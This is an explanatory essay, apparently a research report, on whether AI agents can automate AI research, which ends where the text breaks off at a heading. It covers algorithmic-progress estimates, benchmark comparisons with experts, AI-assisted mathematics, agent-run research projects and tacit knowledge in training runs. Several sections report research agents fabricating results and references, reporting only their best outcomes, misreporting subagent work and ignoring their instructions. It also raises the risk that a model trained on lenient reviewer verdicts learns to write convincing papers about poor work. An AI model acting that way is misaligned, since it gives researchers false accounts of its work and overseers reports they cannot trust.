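That architecture is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. They extended this trend to the budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times:

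| Source | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. On this scale, a tenfold gain followed by a hundredfold gain would count as one third and two thirds of the total.

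Two changes therefore account for 88% of the estimated progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures rather than refining existing ones. This favours the critics if inventing such an architecture is one of the few tasks that require general ability.

But only one of the two changes was a new architecture, and the other corrected a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending too much of a growing budget on larger models and too little on more data, partly because they relied on small experiments. DeepMind researchers found a better balance in 2022 by measuring more carefully. An AI could make this kind of discovery by designing good experiments, if it had enough chips.

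The 352-fold figure is also uncertain. It is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend grow large when it is extended that far. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out later gains from training models to reason. It also didn't test improvements in data, which may matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, through better algorithms or better data. If much of this progress comes from data, less of it may depend on rare ideas.

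The evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, is different. METR sorted the contest's 77 records by how deep their ideas were and found that shallow and moderate ideas produced about a 21-fold speed-up, which is almost nine-tenths of the 31-fold total on a logarithmic scale. Ideas that contestants invented for the speedrun produced a speed-up of only 1.6 times, compared with 6.7 times for ideas imported directly from elsewhere and 3.0 times for adapted ones.

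These findings are compatible, because the speedrun started with a transformer. Small improvements can achieve a lot once somebody has made the big discovery. The contestants could also use ideas from thousands of other researchers. A fully automated laboratory could do the same as long as people outside it kept publishing, but if AI replaced those people too, AI would have to supply the new ideas.

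Testing ideas on small models could also miss the next transformer. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. A laboratory that tests ideas on small models and keeps only those that improve them would discard such an algorithm, just as the search in the maze discarded robots that moved away from the goal.

### Could small improvements be enough?

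Clark doubts that AI needs radical ideas to improve itself, but expects it to progress more slowly without them. Cunningham and Shetty allow for a worse outcome, in which AI runs out of improvements it can find and progress stalls until people find more.

In their apple-picking model, which METR used to explain why agents fall behind experts on large budgets, agents can reach only a fraction λ of the apples, or possible improvements:

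apples remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. If λ is 0.6 and nobody spends anything on people, 40% of the apples will stay on the tree no matter how much a company spends on agents. A better model raises λ and allows another burst of progress.

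If AI agents discover ways to improve AI itself, their discoveries also make the next generation of agents more capable. Suppose that each one-unit gain in capability brings 20 more discoveries within reach, and each discovery adds 0.04 units of capability. The first unit leads to a further 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, and the total gain levels off at five units. With 30 discoveries per unit, each unit leads to a further 1.2, and growth speeds up without help from people.

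So whether small improvements are enough depends on how many are left just beyond the reach of today's agents. Nobody knows this number, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their model only a proof of concept. The model also leaves out the limited supply of chips for experiments. But it shows that AI could automate its own improvement without ever making the hardest discoveries, or could fail to do so despite making many real ones.

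### What TasteVal's experts and models came up with

TasteVal, the test of experimental judgment, allows a direct comparison of how original experts and AI models are. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the solutions that each had chosen as final into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of experts' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
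| Composed | Combines existing components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of an existing component | 8% |
| Invented | Has a structural component with no precedent in the literature | 0% |

They classified 540 solutions from 18 models and found no inventions. They also checked about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs and found none there either. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than one solution in 30 in the Modified class.

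The experts did this kind of research well without inventing anything either, so the models' lack of inventions doesn't show that they are less original than people. Still, better solutions tended to involve more than tuning. Most solutions with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, while most of those above it were Composed.

However, the comparison can't show that AI and experts are equally inventive. The percentages for experts are based on only about 25 solutions. Even if one expert solution in ten were an invention, a group of 25 would contain none about 7% of the time. Each task also allowed just 40 hours on a single chip, which isn't much time to develop a new architecture. The field may need only a few major inventions a decade from many thousands of projects, and neither 25 nor 540 solutions are enough to measure a rate that low.

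The labels are uncertain too. Another model, Claude Fable 5.0, assigned them after searching the literature, and almost any idea resembles something already published. Under a strict reading, even parts of the transformer had precedents, since older networks already used attention, its central mechanism.

The large share of Composed solutions fits a common view of creativity. In the lecture *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Jones (2026) describes new ideas as combinations of existing ones. But there are too many combinations to try. A thousand known techniques can form about 166 million groups of three, so a researcher needs judgment to pick the promising ones.

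AI has an advantage in drawing on distant fields. Jones cites evidence that researchers' work has less impact the further they move from their own field, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. Today's language models are trained on text about every field. If good ideas often come from combining distant fields, this broad knowledge is useful for AI research, and a narrowly trained system would lack some of it. That partly supports the critics, though knowledge of many fields is a much lower bar than the ability to do most jobs in them.

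### New results in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can produce something new comes from mathematics, where experts can check whether an answer is right. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at well-known lists of open problems and counted three that AI had helped to resolve in 2026:

- Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind, and it was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.
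- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, showing that the answer was negative.
- OpenAI's Astra constructed a group (a mathematical structure that describes symmetries) that finite permutations can't approximate well. This answers half of Green's Problem 100.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is especially good evidence, because it is hard to find but fairly easy to check. Checking it requires calculating a determinant and showing, for example, that the function sends two different points to the same place. A model could hardly have copied a counterexample from its training data if mathematicians had searched for one for decades without success.

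When METR made its count in August, Green hadn't yet marked either of his problems as solved. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that errors probably remain. It calls the three results weak evidence that mathematics is speeding up.

The record also includes many failures. Clark describes a project that tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians considered even mildly interesting. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, that some 600 remained, and that AI was "knocking off the easiest". METR reports that solutions have become much more frequent in 2026, but the dates of the solutions are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons that nobody has explained.

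It is often unclear how much people contributed to a model's result. Anthropic says that an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude produced a related result but didn't solve the problem. METR points out that a generic request like this can hide the expertise that goes into choosing a problem, training the model and checking its answer.

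AI has succeeded in mathematics but has not yet visibly sped up the search for better algorithms. METR examined seven long-running efforts, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a chess engine and a data compression contest, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. This is puzzling because their results, like those in mathematics, are easy to check. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, these problems may be harder for AI, or people may have spent less on applying AI to them.

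The mathematical results count against the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know. But Smale, Green and Erdős had already decided which questions were worth asking, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how much computing power is available. Labs have no such check for a new architecture intended for large models.

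## Carrying a project from an open question to a finding

When an AI proves a theorem, mathematicians can check the proof. Most AI research projects end in something less definite, such as a claim that a method works and an explanation of why. The researcher has to decide what evidence would support the claim, when to drop an approach, and whether the result is good enough to publish.

The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents tested this whole process. Each project came from an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the agent's paper as they would a NeurIPS submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

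### Two questions and six days

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked whether they could break a chatbot's personality down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights.

The other came from Viet Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Toronto. It concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data stop resembling the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data, stay silent when the data changed harmlessly, and use a property specific to this kind of model.

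Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model use, further credits for renting chips, its own Linux machine and access to the web. An agent could also start subagents, extra copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee, and three outside AI tools could also review drafts. The agents had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues later added a sixth.

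### How the Toronto run went wrong

The agent working on the Toronto question began well. It reviewed the literature competently and came up with six approaches. Nguyen noted that its ideas resembled his group's first attempts.

Within 14 hours, the agent had tested and abandoned all six approaches. Its tests used real tables, but it had altered the data to imitate the problem. With more than 100 hours left, it could have designed stronger tests, or started a subagent that hadn't been told about the failures and might have proposed something else. Instead, it decided to write a paper arguing that looking inside the model doesn't help, and it kept to that plan. Kirgis and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack. The agent often re-ran individual experiments, but it never reconsidered the project.

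The agent had little trouble with the engineering. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. It also checked the statistics after a later experiment seemed to overturn its conclusion, and found an error.

The agent then put its draft through ten rounds of AI review, and every round returned a "Weak Reject". The AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures doesn't prove that no measure would work. This was also Nguyen's main objection when he graded the paper. The agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, but it needed a stronger experiment or a new idea.

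This response involves two of the five failures that Kirgis and colleagues identify. The agent didn't find a creative way around the criticism, and it misjudged how serious the criticism was, giving the fatal objection similar weight to the many minor ones listed with it.

The paper did offer a new test, which beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Nguyen thought the test closely copied earlier work. The agent had also written its own version of one rival method instead of using the public code, so the new test may not have beaten the original method.

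The agent declared the project finished with three and a half hours left, although its own reviewer was still rejecting the paper. Even after the extra day, it had spent well under half of its money. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that it spent $1,235 and the other agent spent $1,130. Both agents could check their budgets at any time and had been told to use what was left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect the agents have little idea how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly.

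The last failure is that the agents drifted from their instructions. They acknowledged the rules about how long to explore, then ignored them. Both papers also ran to a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that without a review.

Nguyen did agree with part of the paper. In his experience, the measures the agent tried don't work. The agent's mistake was to conclude from a few failures that no measure would work.

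### The other run and the grades

The agent working on personality planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. It settled on the first after five hours because early results looked positive. Much later, it gave a rival method the same training budget and found that the method it had chosen was no better, which overturned the paper's main claim.

| | Personality paper | Table data paper |
|---|---|---|
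| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who graded the personality paper, thought it contained one interesting result. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, and the misbehaviour didn't spread.

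Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or invented results to make its paper look better. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and gave them up when the evidence went against them.

### A second model, and what the forecasters expected

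OpenClaw may have held the agents back. A bug made it crash and restart 14 times in the Toronto run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time. The memory loss could explain some of the agents' drift from their instructions, although the run with fewer restarts had the same problems.

To check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the Toronto question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and automatically restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly or write it up. It did find a data set that had changed in the real world, which was an improvement. But its experiments were still too small, and it also ended with a negative finding and no new contribution.

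With the loop, the agent no longer left its budget unspent, but it ran out of money with nearly 100 hours to go. Using a scaffold to stop an agent from finishing early is easier than getting it to plan its spending sensibly.

Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators had predicted how they would go. Not everyone answered every question.

| Prediction | Expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
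| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 | It did |
| It gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | It didn't |
| It reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | No evidence of this |
| The paper has obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Both papers did |
| The agent misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only subagents did, and the main agent caught it |

The median forecast was a 30% chance that the authors would give at least a weak accept. Most forecasters expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgment. They were right about that, but too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty.

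### How much two papers can show

If agents had a 30% chance of success on each paper, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Two rejections are therefore compatible with a fairly high success rate. The detailed record of how the agents failed is more informative than the number of rejections.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, the AI reviewers had no such stake and raised many of the same objections. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses a method that could reduce such bias, though it relies on an AI to judge the research. A published paper's author proposes a follow-up and sets the conditions it must meet, and a grading agent then checks whether another agent's paper meets them.

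A bigger problem is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The original researchers had worked for months and used far more computing time, so the grades compare a short project with a long one. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they assigned only one question from each paper, and that the agents didn't use all the time and money they had. The unused time is a good reason to think a longer deadline alone wouldn't have helped, but we still don't know how a skilled researcher would have done in six days.

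The core team was also known before the project to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose in the paper. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of them, invites people who disagree to join future tests.

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They do not seem to have released any results as of late November 2026, so it is still unknown how newer models would do.

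### Which failures recur elsewhere

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied many more papers in much less depth. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents chose their own questions within 13 computer science topics. Each agent attempted each topic three times, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. Zhang and colleagues then compared the papers with the code and logs behind them.

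| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that don't match the code and logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited for the question | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work that departs from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

None of the papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The three agents differed greatly in how often they made things up. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on them and sometimes invented the results. Codex planned about half as many and often called its papers pilot studies, which avoided overstating the results but limited what the papers could contribute.

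All three agents often ran small experiments, as in the shadow evaluations. A lack of chips doesn't seem to be the cause. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex eight powerful H100 chips instead of one weaker chip, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

AutoResearchEval covers more of science. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned published papers from seven fields into 100 tasks. Each task describes what earlier work had found and left unexplained, but omits the paper's methods and results. In 70 of the tasks, the agent gets no signal of whether it is getting closer to an answer. The other 30 have a measurable target. Eight model-scaffold pairings each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs.

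Experts read a sample of these runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, such as an early error that spreads through later stages, or a goal that shifts during the project. An AI judge with access to all the code and data then looked for the patterns in every run. On 50 runs that the experts also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

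Fei and colleagues conclude that the agents share one underlying weakness: they don't check their results against the evidence, revise those that don't hold up, or ask whether the approach was sound. This closely fits the Toronto run, where the agent kept working on a conclusion that its own reviewer had shown to be unfounded.

But the experts agreed less on failures that involve this kind of self-questioning than on failures that leave a visible trace, such as a report that contradicts the code. Fei and colleagues treat their labels for the self-questioning failures as less certain, and their main conclusion depends on those labels.

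Fei and colleagues also attribute the weakness to the models instead of the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight pairings of model and scaffold. The design can't really establish this, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. The result does suggest that no single scaffold is to blame, but all three could lack the same useful feature. The researchers say they didn't test whether better scaffolds could make up for the weakness.

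虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of Nature's news story on the shadow evaluations, includes the criticism that the agents had too few guardrails and that tighter controls would solve some of their problems.

The available evidence suggests that this is true of some failures and not others:

| Failure | Effect of changing the set-up |
|---|---|
| Invented results | An instruction to double-check subagents' work caught all five known cases in the shadow evaluations |
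| Money left unspent | A restart loop solved this, but the agent then spent too fast |
| Experiments too small | More chips didn't help Codex |
| Staying with a failing approach | Repeated AI reviews and the option of a fresh start didn't help |

Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign their scaffold using the records of earlier trial runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, the same mistake the agents had made in their research.

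*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment on the preprint site alphaXiv, in which 35 laboratories ran agents for twelve weeks on a shared server. The agents published 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents can evidently revise a conclusion when others examine it, which gives some support to the view that the scaffold is to blame for their failures.

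The agents still had few new ideas. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, they often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human papers. They scored the agents' studies higher on experimental rigour (9.0 out of 10 against 7.0) but slightly lower on novelty (7.1 against 7.5). AI judges may be too generous to AI papers, so the high rigour score needs confirmation from human reviewers.

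### Why passing peer review is weak evidence

By 2025, AI systems had written papers that passed peer review, which seems to conflict with these results. The best-known system, The AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that its second version submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Reviewers didn't know which papers were by an AI, and one of the three scored above the threshold for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted by a major language conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

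These results show that AI can produce a paper reviewers find acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can reliably do good research.

One reason is chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS assigned some submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A system can also make many attempts. If each paper had a one in five chance of acceptance, three submissions would give the system a 49% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8³), and 20 would give it a 99% chance. Papers can cost as little as $9, and developers don't have to disclose the rejections.

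Reviewers also judge the paper and rarely check the work behind it, so their scores can be misleading. In ResearchArena, an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for a typical ICLR submission. When reviewing agents could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. The manuscript-only reviewer wasn't good at recognising quality in human papers either. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart.

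The AI Scientist has had such problems. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes how Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested its second version and a similar system called Agent Laboratory. Both invented results when experiments didn't go as expected, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said that detecting this behavior took a lot of detective work, which a volunteer reviewing many papers is unlikely to do.

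### How the same model could do well in TasteVal

In TasteVal, the test of experimental judgment described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best experts' results in less than half the chip time. The shadow evaluations used an older model, Opus 4.8, but the difference in models can't fully explain the weaker results there. Opus 4.8's final scores in TasteVal also matched those of the best experts, yet two sets of authors rejected its papers in the shadow evaluations.

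The tests differ in several ways that probably matter more:

| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise a given score | Answer an open question |
| Feedback | A score, usually within minutes | Reviews that the agent must interpret |
| Originality | Not needed | Part of the grade |
| Human comparison | Experts with the same chip time | Authors who had worked for months |

The most important difference between TasteVal and the Toronto run may be the score. When an approach fails in TasteVal, the Researcher sees a low number that it can't explain away. The agent in the Toronto run got a written rejection, and it could respond by making the paper's claims more modest. Opus 5.0 did worse when TasteVal hid the score, which also suggests that the score matters, though the drop could be due to chance. Even with the score hidden, the goal was to make a model perform well at a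 known task, so the Researcher never had to decide what would count as an answer.

The difference in human baselines also explains some of the gap. Opus 4.8 might have looked better in the shadow evaluations if compared with someone who had six days, and worse in TasteVal if compared with a team that had six months.

The weaknesses are fairly similar. Fable 5.1's careless habits in TasteVal, such as rarely repeating an experiment, may have done little harm only because the scores had little noise. But in an open-ended project, a misleading early result can determine the next five days of work.

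Newer models may have improved on long projects as well. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its own agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight hours. But these tasks are usually parts of a project that a researcher has already planned, and even the longer ones take a day at most.

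### What the failures suggest about generality

These agents can complete some long projects. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a similar set-up, with the older Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app on its own. An app's developer can see whether it runs and can usually tell what to fix next. Agents seem to struggle when they must decide for themselves whether their work is good and what to do if it isn't.

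Other professions need this ability too. A lawyer has to notice when an argument is failing, and a manager has to know when to stop a project. Kirgis and colleagues also point to a test by Epoch AI in which models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complex board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they had learned but didn't get any better. If the same weakness appears in research and in a board game, it is probably general. This supports the critics, because a model that overcame the weakness would probably improve at many other jobs.

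A company might also be able to train the weakness away for research alone. In the agents' self-reviews, AI reviewers rejected every draft of both papers and found many of the flaws that the authors later found. If such a reviewer were reliable, its verdicts could serve as a reward in training, much as a program's score does for verifiable tasks. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer may simply reject everything. The reviewer that Zhang and colleagues examined was too lenient. It recommended accepting 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and a model trained on its verdicts could learn to write convincing papers about poor research.

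## Unwritten know-how in large training runs

With a reliable reviewer, a company could have a model practise on thousands of small research projects, but not on thousands of frontier training runs, because a single run can occupy the company's largest cluster of chips for months. The engineers who look after these runs rely on experience that few papers describe.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps could not. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how.

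The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists relied on tacit knowledge. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defence laboratory had announced it. Nobody succeeded using only written sources. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with somebody who had already built one, and some laboratories failed despite such contact. Advice from people who knew about the laser but hadn't built one didn't help.

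Some of this knowledge passed between laboratories without anyone noticing. One wire in the laser had to be short, but the early builders didn't know that. Those who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire by accident.

Once somebody realises that the wire matters, they can write down its length. Nobody has managed to write down how to recognise a face, but computers learned to do it from huge numbers of photographs. So a machine can sometimes acquire tacit knowledge if it has enough examples, but large training runs don't provide many.

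### What goes wrong, and what engineers have to decide

The simplest problem is broken hardware. The chips in a large run normally work in step and keep exchanging results, so one faulty chip can stop them all. Engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they remove the faulty machine and resume from the last checkpoint. They have to decide how often to save, because each save takes time but longer gaps mean losing more work.

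Meta trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips in late 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines in two months. They estimate that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts.

Meta also released the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. In *OPT-175B*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculates that the chips spent only 52–59% of the run training the model. At the speed Meta reported, the training should have taken about 33 days, but the run took 56 to 63. The true share may be higher, because Meta reported a peak speed.

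Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on about 16,000 chips. Talk slides from sam.onl (2026) report 419 failures in 54 days, or one every three hours. Failures were this frequent because the run used so many chips, even though the rate was only one failure per chip every five or six years.

Automated recovery handled 99% of these failures, which left only a handful for people. In the OPT run, people had handled about a third of the restarts. The two teams may have counted differently, but the change is large. Ordinary recovery software, with no general intelligence, took over work that on-call engineers used to do.

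It is harder to know what to do when the hardware works but training goes wrong. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, which should fall gradually. Sometimes it jumps. It may come back down by itself, or it may keep rising until the model is useless, which engineers call divergence. They must decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier checkpoint, and then what to change to prevent another jump.

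The OPT team tried several remedies during the run:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint and adjust the model's weights in smaller steps | Training recovered |
| Lower the cap on the size of any one adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3 | Helped early in the run |
| Switch to a simpler method of updating the weights | Progress soon stalled, so the team switched back |
| Reset the loss scalar | Fixed some divergences but not others |
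| Install a newer version of the training software | Made training faster and somewhat more stable |

The loss scalar is a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the scalar tended to collapse and the values in the model's last layer rose sharply. They therefore looked for checkpoints that were saved before the collapse and were followed by a fall in those values. They worked out this rule during the run.

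Engineers at OpenAI faced similar uncertainty when they trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025. In a recorded conversation quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, one team member said that the run often looked bad and then turned out to be fine, probably about half the time. Another compared interpreting the noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the same recording.

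Silent errors are worse, because the program keeps running on wrong numbers without warning. GPT-4.5 had one in torch.sum, the function for adding up numbers in the PyTorch library. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that this rare bug led to incorrect results and took extensive work to track down. The visible sign was a crash every hundred or thousand steps, which was easy to dismiss, and the engineers had to decide whether it was worth pursuing. When they voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. Correcting the bug also fixed several problems that had seemed unrelated.

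Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, had to restart the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, because of a silent error. As jianyuh (2025) explains in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, the engineers had split the model's layers across several chips, and each chip should have filled its part with different random starting values. Instead, all the chips used the same random seed. The team found the bug only after training on a trillion tokens, when the model was doing worse than expected.

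A trillion tokens was about 9% of the final run, so the team could accept restarting. The choice would have been much harder if they had found the bug after ten trillion. Engineers can sometimes repair a run without restarting it, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the team's own account, has a section on choosing between the two.

A test on a model that fits on one chip couldn't have revealed this bug, because it occurs only when several chips share a layer. Small tests can mislead in other ways. The OPT team left out some subsets of a large text collection, partly because those subsets seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model unstable, but the full model, more than 100 times larger, still diverged.

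Before a large run, engineers therefore have to decide which improvements to trust and how much testing to do first. Dobson notes in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 chip hours, more than half as much as the final run. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before training started and did several large test runs. Training was still far slower than predicted at first, and the estimated time to completion was around two years until the engineers fixed some of the problems during the run.

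### The argument that this know-how resists automation

Language models can read published reports on training runs. Hugging Face points out that these reports show what worked and make each decision look obvious in hindsight, but leave out the late-night debugging.

People make up for this by looking after real runs, but those are rare and expensive. The GPT-4.5 project took about two years and, according to one team member, almost all of OpenAI's effort. To get equivalent experience, an AI would have to work on the few runs that matter, where mistakes are costly. Some of the knowledge is also spread across a team, so the AI couldn't get it all from one expert.

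The knowledge also goes out of date, because even someone who knows the last system thoroughly will meet new problems on the next. OpenAI couldn't reuse GPT-4's software unchanged for GPT-4.5, partly because no single cluster had enough chips and the run had to span several. New kinds of chips fail more often until engineers learn their faults. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the GPT-4.5 system was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would require better ways to tolerate faults.

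Good results on small training programs, including Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, are weak evidence of ability to do this kind of work. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, includes a one-chip version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 9.69%, which corresponds to cutting the training time by about a tenth, while the best human solution cuts it by 72%. OpenAI says that progress on this test doesn't demonstrate "the ability to design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

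### What laboratories can give an AI

Only some of this knowledge is missing from public text. Meta published its logbook, and Hugging Face published its playbook. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture for people new to training language models at scale, gives practical lessons from runs on two supercomputers, including how to set up automatic restarts. These sources cover many of the same kinds of failure, though they don't cover the newest frontier systems.

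A more important reply is that AI companies have their own code, logs and engineers' messages about what went wrong, so they don't depend on public text. The messages are especially useful because they may record a diagnosis that isn't in the logs.

OpenAI's debugging test gives some idea of how well models work with private systems. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, along with six tasks about finding misbehaviour in models. GPT-5.5 scored 50% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%. Models can evidently find many such bugs without a public explanation when they can inspect the code and experiments.

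However, every debugging task in that test contains a real bug. The GPT-4.5 engineers first had to judge whether anything was wrong, and about half of their worries were unfounded. An agent that stopped a large run at every suspicious sign would waste a lot of chip time, even if it were excellent at finding bugs.

Agents also appear to be replacing advice from colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI reported growing use of agents for technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers were posting less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help, and the company knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Several teams had noticed fewer people coming to their troubleshooting sessions, and one had stopped holding them.

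One would expect this if agents had acquired some of the local know-how that researchers used to get from one another. But the account comes from OpenAI itself, and the questions that disappeared may have been the easy ones. People at the company still decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

Agents that look after training runs could also gain experience. A company could train later models on records of what its agents tried, and every copy of those models would benefit, whereas a human engineer who changes jobs takes much of that experience along. This should work best for frequent problems. Llama 3's run alone produced 419 examples of failure. Choosing which new training method to include in a frontier run might produce one example a year, and nobody finds out how the run would have gone with a different choice.

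People can also turn experience into software once they understand a problem. According to Weights & Biases, the improvements made for GPT-4.5 meant OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. So experienced engineers are probably needed most for the largest runs and the newest hardware, while older runs become easier to automate.

### Did GPT-5.6 Sol train another model?

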